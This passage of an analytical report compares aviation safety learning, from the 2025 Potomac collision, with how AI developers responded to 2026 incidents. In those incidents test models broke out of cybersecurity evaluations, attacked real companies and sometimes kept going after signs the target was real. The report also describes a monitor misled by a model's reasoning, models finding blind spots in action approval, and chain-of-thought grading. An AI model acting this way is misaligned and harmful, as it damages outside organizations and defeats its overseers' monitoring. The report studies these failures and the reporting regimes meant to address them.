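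On the evening of January 29, 2025, a regional jet flown by PSA Airlines for American Airlines was about to land on runway 33 at Washington National. An Army Black Hawk was flying down the Potomac on helicopter Route 4. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how much evidence of the danger existed before the collision.

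Helicopters on Route 4 were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending normally to runway 33, and closer if it flew further out over the water. Most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed thought the height limit kept them safely apart from airliners, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that. As in the crash of Flight 514, pilots were relying on a protection that the FAA was not providing. The Black Hawk was also above the limit, at about 278 feet.

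After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group. It proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway, but members remembered no formal reply. One recalled hearing that security or the continuity of government operations made the move impossible. In 2022 the group proposed marking the area on the helicopter chart as a "hotspot". The FAA's chart office rejected the idea because the office used that term only for hazards on the ground.

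Airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 times a month. Many of these encounters would have been routine, with a pilot watching the other aircraft and keeping clear. The 85 encounters at less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically are more worrying. Of 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 over 13 months, 260 exceeded the height limit at least once.

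Several organizations had part of this evidence.

| Organization | What it had | Why it missed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Its own accident and near-miss reports | No near-miss reports came from the area, and the Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data or take part in ASIAS |
| PSA Airlines | Pilots' reports, its own flight data and pooled airline data | It could not see the FAA's radar records of close encounters |
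| FAA's air traffic organization | Nearly all the data, including radar records | It did not use radar data to track close encounters, and its reviewers judged cases individually |

An automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision. Because pilots were allowed to keep clear of other aircraft by eye, two aircraft could come dangerously close without either pilot breaking a rule.

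The usual safety measures understated the collision risk near Washington National. Collision-avoidance systems there instructed airline crews to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the systems on these airliners do not give such instructions below about 900 feet, where the encounters near runway 33 took place. Milder alerts still sounded at that height, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them. ASIAS had found some risk near two bridges further from the airport but could not detect it closer in.

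Written reports were also easy to overlook for an analyst who read them as they arrived. Controllers had filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the area since 2013, and 90 of them, about one in 1,900, described close calls between helicopters and airliners. An analyst who searched for that problem would have found a long history of it.

The controllers' working group had found the danger even without more data. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the NTSB's board that fear of retaliation for raising safety issues was part of the culture of the FAA's air traffic organization. The FAA was also supposed to review its helicopter charts every year, but it could not produce records of any review of this chart.

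The FAA changed Route 4 only after the fatal collision, although evidence of the danger had been available for years. It restricted helicopter flights immediately and removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts within seven weeks. It also used its radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes.

Investigators also found that helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners. When one operator learned that its aircraft had done so, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events and publish a database of close encounters. The notices would tell operators about their own near misses and the database would let others see the pattern, but the FAA would still have to decide how to respond.

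### What each arrangement can and cannot do

| Arrangement | Steps it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | Hearing of an accident and learning its causes | Others must act on the recommendations |
| Airworthiness directives | Judging relevance, making a change and keeping it | The regulator may choose the wrong remedy, or an airline may not carry it out |
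| NASA's reporting system | Hearing of near misses | Reports may lack detail, and nobody has to respond |
| Airline programmes and pooled data | Hearing of near misses and comparing one's own risk with others' | Outsiders see little, and recorders miss some hazards |
| CAST | Judging relevance and agreeing on changes | Members may overlook dangers that have not yet caused an accident |

Aviation is strongest at the first two steps, hearing of events and learning their causes. The third step is judging whether an accident is relevant. A regulator's directive spares each airline from making that judgement, but it makes the regulator's own judgement more important. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA relied on pilots to prevent another, and airlines everywhere relied on the FAA's judgement.

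Lessons last longest when they are part of the equipment or the rules. A smoke detector works even if a new pilot has never heard of the Air Canada fire. A lesson that depends on people repeating a task is easier to lose, as the missing annual reviews of the Washington helicopter chart suggest.

The FAA can make airlines act on a warning, for example by ordering them to repair an aircraft, but nobody outside the agency could order it to move Route 4. The NTSB can only make recommendations to the FAA, and had not made one about the position of Route 4 before the collision.

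## What AI developers did after one another's failures

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, had a series of similar failures in 2026 in which a model under test gained unauthorized access to a real outside system. The dates of these test breaches are public, and developers mostly chose for themselves how to respond. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered the breaches. A developer that changed something soon after a competitor's breach was therefore probably not just complying with a rule.

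Developers test how well a model can break into computers because criminals might use it for that. They, or an outside company they hire, give the model an imaginary company's network to attack and see how far it gets. They usually switch off the released product's safeguards, which would hide what the model can do. The test is safe only if the model cannot harm anything real.

### Anthropic's search

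On July 21 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two days later its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began, because some records suggested that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three breaches. It notified the affected organizations on July 27, but was still trying to reach one of them when it published the report on July 30.

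OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic says it did, the search began within two days of the disclosure, and it looked for much the same thing that had happened at OpenAI. The earliest of the three breaches dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had reached had noticed anything. This is Anthropic's own account of its diligence, but the search turned up something embarrassing that nobody outside the company knew about.

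After OpenAI's models escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about, Anthropic's staff sensibly searched for any sign that Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed, whatever the cause. They found that the company's models had used an internet connection that should not have been there. A search only for escapes through unknown software flaws would have missed this.

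A smaller search could easily have missed the breaches, which occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 10,000 about a 36% chance. A developer that found nothing in a modest check could have felt reassured without good reason.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, reported a fourth breach, from January, that the first search had missed. That search had relied on an AI agent to go through the records, and it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the breaches. Anthropic then searched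 about 481 million records from many kinds of tests and training and found no other case as serious.

### One tester and four developers

All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv that tests models for several developers. OpenAI, Meta and Google also had breaches in Irregular's tests. The Hugging Face breach was a separate event (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), although some news reports have confused it with the breaches in Irregular's tests.

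Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also entered a real website during a test, according to OpenAI (2026). Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's coverage, reports that Meta said it had also heard about its own breach from Irregular. Irregular says it notified all the developers concerned in late July.

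| Developer | How it learned of a breach in Irregular's tests | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, July 23–24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular | Early August |
| Google | Notice from Irregular, late July | September 18, after a newspaper report |

Of the four companies that made similar announcements within two months, only Anthropic says it found its breaches by searching for them. The others say they heard from a supplier. A supplier's notice about a company's own tests is not evidence that the company learned from a competitor, so the timing of the announcements does not show that all four examined themselves in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

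The other three developers might have found their breaches without Irregular's help if they had had more time. Only eight days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and Irregular's notice to OpenAI, which was still investigating the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic took two days to start searching and one more to find the breaches, so eight days could have been enough, but a company that took two weeks to organize a search would not have been negligent. Once Irregular had told the others, nobody could find out what they would have done on their own.

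OpenAI also benefited from its own disclosure. Its announcement about Hugging Face led to Anthropic's search, and Anthropic's findings led Irregular to review its records, where it found a breach by an OpenAI model. When competitors share a supplier, a firm that makes a disclosure can receive some of the benefit itself within days.

Like the reactor manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, Irregular could see failures at several customers, who could not see one another's. It passed on the warning much faster, telling OpenAI within two days. But on August 7 it declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected, although, by its own later account, it had already informed Google. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it held back its own report until its customers had commented publicly. Other testing companies, and developers that did not use Irregular,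 had to wait for the details.

### What went wrong in the tests

Developers could recognize the same weakness elsewhere only if they knew what had caused it, and the accounts of the cause differ somewhat. Irregular describes a single underlying issue in one test scenario, in which the imaginary company happened to share its name with a real website. Anthropic describes three breaches in three different scenarios, only one of which involved a shared name. In all three, the model could reach the internet even though it had been told it could not.

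The companies also give different reasons for that. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite a misconfiguration, and Anthropic adds a misunderstanding with Irregular. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically did have internet access. In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the company had not configured the isolation controls and had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

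The lesson for others depends on the cause. If a technician forgot a setting, other testers should check their settings. If two companies each misunderstood what the other had agreed to, companies should check what they have promised each other, because every setting might be as one side intended. The crew of TWA Flight 514 and their controller had this kind of misunderstanding.

Irregular's faulty test environment explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. Some coverage nonetheless treated Irregular's error as the whole explanation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents concern how developers manage suppliers rather than what models can do, because they came from one faulty environment and not from four developers separately losing control of their models. This usefully corrects the impression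 of four unconnected escapes. Anthropic changed its mind about why the models attacked between July and September.

### "Otherwise quite different"

In its July account Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, and then called its own incidents "otherwise quite different". It gave four reasons:

1. It had found its breaches through its own review, before the affected organizations noticed.
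2. Its models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had exploited a new flaw to escape.
3. The breaches were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend.
4. Its most recent model had stopped once it realized that the target was real.

Anthropic acted on the similarity before it listed the differences, so it cannot have been dismissing OpenAI's breach altogether, although a list like this may look like the distancing through differencing that Cook and Woods described. It is still worth checking whether a difference would have prevented the failure.

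Anthropic's review could not have prevented breaches that had already happened. The models got out in different ways, which require different repairs, since patching a previously unknown flaw does not close a connection that someone left open. But the difference is not reassuring, because a model's use of an open connection does not show whether it would exploit a flaw if the connection were closed.

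By September Anthropic had withdrawn its third reason. It now thought its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on with the task, and had been reckless about possible harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its investigators had rerun the models from various points in the records, changing the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried the investigators most, behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes none of the breaches would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

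The reruns also weakened the fourth reason. The model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of its reruns, so Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been luck. In July the company had cited the model's stopping as grounds for cautious optimism, though it had also warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic then tested its models in simulations that recreated parts of its own breaches and of other companies' incidents, including one inspired by the Hugging Face breach. In a recreation of Anthropic's own faulty exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Mythos 5 was also the most willing of the models tested to leave its test environment. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour outside them, but the results suggest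 that its models might have behaved badly in OpenAI's situation too, which the July list had given readers reason to doubt.

Anthropic took 41 days to go from listing differences to testing for similarities. During that time it made another comparison in its own favour. After OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its work, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true of Anthropic's released products, but the breaches took place in tests for which it had deliberately switched those guardrails off.

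### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's practical changes are better evidence of learning than either of its public explanations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated August 31, describes a system that watches for a model probing the limits of a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

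Anthropic checked recent tests that it had run itself, without Irregular. It found no case in which a model broke out to reach something it should not have, but it found various configuration errors that models had used. None led to a breach of an outside system. These near misses show that the weakness was not unique to Irregular. Anthropic would have had no reason to look for them if it had treated the matter as a supplier's mistake.

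Not every new safeguard worked. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of the breaches, those designed to block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic reported this failure and is trying to correct it.

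It is too early to tell whether the changes will last. Some are now built into software and the tests that every new model must go through, so they don't depend on anyone remembering July 2026. The agreements with outside testers are more fragile. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests before a release, and carefully checking the set-up before each run will take up some of that time.

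### OpenAI's responses

OpenAI learned mostly from its own failures. On July 20, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said in a post that it had paused internal use of a new model after earlier incidents. The model, built to work for long periods, could find blind spots in the system that approved its actions. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards and turned the failures it had seen into tests. This direct learning came too late or covered too little to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

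OpenAI's first account of that breach was also incomplete. By the end of July, it had found that its models had reached more outside organizations and services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team. Anyone who had read only the first announcement would have had too narrow an idea of what to look for, although Anthropic evidently learned enough from it to start looking.

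On August 4, OpenAI reported the breach in Irregular's test and stressed that it was separate from the Hugging Face breach and that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use of its products. Both points were true, but the second was irrelevant because the danger lay in the tests. OpenAI also wrote that the incidents pointed to the same broader challenge, and said it would review how it arranges outside tests, including internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. It planned to bring together government institutes, independent testers and other developers to work on shared practices.

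A review of future arrangements is useful, but it differs from the search Anthropic had asked other developers to make. New rules for testers would not reveal whether a model had already broken into someone's systems during an old test. OpenAI could find that out only by going back through its records, as Irregular's notice had just shown.

### A test that began four days later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, also had an incident that week. On July 25 it began a cybersecurity test with the safeguards that block cyberattacks switched off. It deliberately gave the models internet access to make the conditions realistic. Its security monitoring detected unusual activity on July 28, and staff contained it within about an hour.

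The institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of them by OpenAI's model, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute had told the models which systems they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and it thinks this may have contributed.

The test started four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's halt evidently did not cover this test, although the model was Anthropic's. Anthropic had not yet disclosed its breaches publicly, so the institute may have known only about the Hugging Face case. Both tests let a capable model with its safeguards off reach real systems, but the institute could reasonably have seen no connection, because the model in the Hugging Face case had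 escaped from a sealed environment and the institute had opened its environment on purpose. Sharing Anthropic's preliminary findings on July 24 might have made the connection obvious.

Anthropic called the institute's tests "not representative" of its production models, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, which relays a BBC report. OpenAI made a similar point. This might reassure readers worried about the released products, but it gives no reason to expect the next unreleased model to behave better in a test.

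### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had entered another organization's systems during a test run by Irregular. It attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, noted the resemblance to other developers' incidents, and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. The statement does not show whether Meta went on to examine other tests, whether run by other companies or by Meta itself.

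Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after Irregular told it that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. It confirmed the breaches on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had learned of them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not considered public disclosure necessary. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Auch Google-KI Gemini ist aus Testsystemen ausgebrochen*, Google's reason was that no harm had been done, and it argued that its safety measures had worked because the model stopped once it identified the systems as real. An expert interviewed by the Journal thought Google should have informed the public.

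Google notified the authorities, made sure that the three companies knew what had happened, and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* and Sabin. It may therefore have fixed everything that needed fixing, but other developers could not learn from three more cases of how a model behaves when it unexpectedly reaches real systems.

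Google's statement is also weak reassurance. Its model stopped in all three cases, but only after gaining access, and three cases are too few to show that it stops reliably. A model that stops half the time would stop in all three about one time in eight. Nine days before Google's statement, Anthropic had published its finding that a model which stopped once went on attacking in most reruns. Rerunning Gemini from the same points would show how often it stops, and Anthropic had already described how to do this.

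### Warnings before July

Developers had earlier signs of trouble. An OpenAI employee told TIME that the Hugging Face breach looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that there had been related incidents inside the company. Blumenthal (2026) quoted the remark in a US Senate letter to OpenAI and asked the company to explain it. If OpenAI's staff were familiar with such incidents, its competitors could not learn from them, because the warnings had stopped at the first of the five steps.

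OpenAI had also kept quiet about an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. On September 4, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Anyone could read the wiki, but another developer would have had to know where to look.

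Anthropic's warnings were easier to find because it had described milder forms of the same behaviour in the reports it publishes with new models. One model had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and another had taken reckless steps to search for users' credentials. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect anything as severe as the breaches. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was real and that it was simulated.

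These examples resemble the near misses from which organizations often learn little. Price-fixing in a simulation harms nobody, and a model's search for credentials that causes no damage can seem like an odd result in a long report. Any competitor could have read the reports and tested its own models for the same behavior. It is unclear how many did, because developers rarely say which competitor's report prompted a test.

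### Written reasoning that affected rewards

Another pair of failures, earlier in 2026, looks at first like one developer learning from another. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. During training, a reward signal scores a model's actions and makes it more likely to repeat those that score well. If the written reasoning also affects the score, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer shows what it is doing. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning from affecting the score.

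In April 2026 Anthropic reported that training had exposed some of its models' written reasoning to the reward signal. In May OpenAI reported a similar fault and shared its analysis to inform users and other researchers. Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models* describes the accidental scoring as limited and says it affected some released models.

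Anthropic's report may have prompted OpenAI to check its own training, but the order of events fits a coincidence just as well. Both companies had a policy to protect and an interest in finding violations of it, and OpenAI could have begun looking before April. Traders Union's short account does not mention Anthropic. Krieger could compare many drug projects to tell learning from coincidence, but here there are only two reports. The date OpenAI started its search would help settle the matter, and an internal message asking for a check because of Anthropic's report would settle it.

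The Anthropic case also raises doubts about direct learning. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, criticized Anthropic for repeating an error that Anthropic itself had made before. If the criticism is right, the company had all the facts about the earlier error and could not have doubted that they were relevant, but still failed to prevent it from happening again. That would be a failure at the fourth or fifth step, when a firm has to change its practice and keep the change. A developer that cannot reliably learn from its own mistakes will probably struggle to learn from a competitor's, which it knows less about.

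Faults like this also make later breaches harder to investigate. In July, Anthropic and one set of its monitors relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. According to Fortune, OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, can reveal about possible misbehaviour. Nobody has shown that the accidental scoring caused either problem. But developers need reasoning they can trust to find out why a model did something and tell competitors what to look for.

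### The developers nobody hears about

The public record is biased towards developers that found something and announced it. Morris reports in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also had a model reach an outside site through a gap in its test environment. Neither xAI nor Microsoft is among the four developers whose breaches Irregular has confirmed. They may have searched and found nothing, searched and kept quiet, or not searched at all. The same is true of most Chinese developers. Their silence doesn't show that they dismissed other developers' failures, because a developer has little reason to announce a search that found nothing.

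METR is an exception among testing organizations. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that it had made an initial scan of its own tests and had no evidence of any agents hacking third parties. Reporting a negative result is useful to others, who can otherwise hear only about the tests that went wrong. The scan also suggests that METR was learning from others' failures, since nobody had accused it of the same problem.

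### Learning, publicity and liability

Developers had reasons other than safety to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing stock market listings that could value each at around $1 trillion, and some experts questioned the timing of their disclosures. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that members of Congress from both parties had introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. The co-founder of an AI data company suggested that even developers with no legal duty to disclose might want to get ahead of lawmakers and regulators, according to 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's coverage.

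Publicity explains the announcements better than it explains Anthropic's search. Once Anthropic had told three organizations and a supplier with several other clients, the news was likely to come out, so it had good reason to publish first. But it did not have to look through 141,006 records. Fear of being the next company in the headlines may have contributed to that decision, but a search motivated by fear is still vicarious learning. The motive matters more for predicting what will happen next time, because a developer that responds to headlines may do nothing about a competitor's near miss that gets no publicity.

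Anthropic's September reversal is harder to explain as public relations, because it made the company's models look worse and its July statement look hasty. But the reversal also partly served the company's interest. Anthropic used the findings to support its call for developers to coordinate a slowdown in frontier AI, and a serious account of the danger strengthens that argument.

Legal risk discourages developers from searching for breaches. A developer that finds one must decide whether to tell the victim, and telling the victim provides evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic searched despite this risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer when Martin asked whether affected organizations were considering legal action, or whether police had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences. Google's lawyers may have influenced its public silence, but it did notify the victims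 and the authorities, the parties most likely to take legal action against it. Concern for its reputation therefore seems at least as likely to explain the silence as fear of liability.

There are fewer independent cases than announcements. Four developers had breaches in one company's tests. The company attributes the breaches to a single cause, and three of the developers learned of the problem from the same source, so counting them as four independent observations would exaggerate the evidence. Every developer also heard of OpenAI's disclosure at about the same time, so there is no unexposed group for comparison.

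The evidence supports a definite judgement about only one developer, Anthropic, which quickly changed its practice because of a competitor's failure. Anthropic also overstated how different its own failures were, then corrected itself after closer study, so it both dismissed and learned from failures within weeks. OpenAI acted on its own failures and on a notice from a supplier. Meta and Google also acted on a notice. Google believed the public did not need to know, but that was a decision about disclosure and doesn't show how seriously it took the problem internally. The two reports on written reasoning are consistent with either learning or coincidence.

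METR, an outside investigator, may be able to say more about Anthropic. Its agreement with the company covers records from beyond the period of the breaches and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, which both sides can extend. On November 5 METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate from the investigation of the breaches. METR does not appear to have published findings from that investigation by then. Its investigators could check whether staff had noticed signs of the breaches before July 21 and how the company came to describe them as operational failures. No comparable investigation of the Irregular breaches at OpenAI, Meta or Google has come to light, so there would still be little to compare Anthropic's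 learning with.

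## What channels AI developers have for sharing incidents

After the 2026 test breaches, developers heard about one another's failures from public announcements and from Irregular, the supplier they shared. More formal channels include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members can exchange information in confidence, and laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to report some incidents to governments. Nvidia and other technology companies have also proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), modelled on NASA's reporting system for pilots.

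| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | What competitors receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six members, if they choose | None fixed | None | Other members | Possibly full technical detail |
| SAFE (draft) | Members | Unauthorized access, leaks, some near misses | Four business days | SAFE, and later the public | Preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate |
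| California and New York laws | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | State officials | At most a summary without names |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general models | Serious harm | Usually 2 to 15 days | Public authorities | No direct notice |
| White House accord | Six signatories | None | None | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Whatever companies raise when they meet |
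| Public databases | Anyone | Published harm, sometimes near harm | None | Everyone | Public facts in a searchable form |
| Developer's own account | The developer | Its own decision | None | Everyone | Whatever it publishes |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three subjects the agreement covers: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act on its own. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as checking their own systems for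 the same weakness.

A model that breaks into a real company would probably fall under the agreement's category of dangerous capabilities. The agreement less clearly covers a badly configured test environment, because its first category concerns flaws in the models themselves. Yet the open internet connection was the part of the Irregular breaches that another developer could most easily have checked for.

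In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum says its members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and safety protocols. It says this has helped them make their models safer, but it describes no specific cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of developers, had already said that the details of how the agreement is used were unclear.

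The best-documented use of the Frontier Model Forum is sharing information about copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use it to tell each other about Chinese competitors that train cheaper models on the output of American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. This shows that the channel works, but the companies are reporting what outsiders do to them. Each loses customers if the copying succeeds and can report it without admitting a failure of its own, so it risks much less than it would by reporting its own accident.

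No public account describes members sharing news of the test breaches through the Forum. OpenAI, Google and Meta, all members, say they heard about their breaches from Irregular. Anthropic may also have warned them in confidence, but outsiders cannot tell. The Forum's members do not include xAI, the Chinese developers, or testing companies such as Irregular, but the Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

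### Reports that stop at the government

The Forum distinguishes sharing, in which participants both give and receive information, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority. Legislators have mostly required incident reporting. Officials may then learn enough to supervise the reporting company without its competitors learning anything.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the legal definitions. California's SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

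1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

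California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

The Hugging Face breach may not have met the threshold for mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that only the fourth kind of reportable event can occur without actual harm, and that it must meet several conditions. One is that the models hid what they were doing, which OpenAI's models may not have done when they broke out of a test. Another, that the test was not meant to elicit the behavior, was arguably met because the test was not meant to elicit an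 attack on a real company. The hardest condition to establish is materially increased catastrophic risk, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether these conditions hold, so the conditions should not decide whether officials get one.

These state laws require a report to include little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers to require reports of unexpected dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt, and to give agencies power to investigate.

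The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends mainly on harm that has already happened. Article 73 of its AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. That could include a breach during testing, although it is uncertain how far the duty extends to unreleased models.

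The European Commission may exchange confidential information with governments outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Arnold and Llerena hope American officials will benefit from this. A competitor in California would still depend on those officials to pass on a warning.

### One breach, two channels

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a developer discovers that an unreleased model broke into a real company during a test. The test environment had no ordinary internet connection, but a program that collected logs could send data to outside addresses, and the model used it to get out. The model guessed a password, copied some customer records and stopped. Nobody was hurt. A rival uses the same program in its own tests.

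The developer's lawyers first consider California's law. Nobody stole the model's weights, and nobody was injured, so they turn to the law's fourth definition of a reportable incident. If the model did not try to hide, they will probably conclude that the developer doesn't have to report anything. If it disguised its traffic to avoid monitoring, they might decide to report, and would have until March 16.

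The state's emergency office would then receive the date and a brief description. SB 53 allows the office to inform the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but exempts the report from public-records requests. The office publishes only an annual summary, which combines reports and leaves out names. In 2028 the rival might read that a model had deceived its developer the year before, but would have no reason to look at its own logging program.

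The developer's safety team could also describe the logging fault to the other Forum members on March 2, and the rival could fix the same fault that afternoon. But the developer has no duty to tell them, and if it stayed silent, the other members would probably never know. A rival outside the Forum would get no warning either way.

A state official with the authority to forward warnings could close part of this gap. Arnold and Llerena propose that governments tell vulnerable companies about weaknesses where appropriate. That would help here only if the developer's report mentioned the logging program, which current law doesn't require.

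### An exchange with deadlines

Under SAFE, a draft proposal, companies would have to report incidents so that their competitors could learn from them. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and others drafted it through the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the draft in August.

Members would have to report when an AI system entered someone else's system without authorization, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident even if their model treated the target as a simulation, as some models apparently did in the 2026 breaches.

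In the hypothetical case, the first confidential report would be due on March 5. The developer would publish preliminary facts by March 31, where appropriate, and describe its repairs by May 30. It would also preserve records of the model's instructions, actions and permissions. An Nvidia executive compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder.

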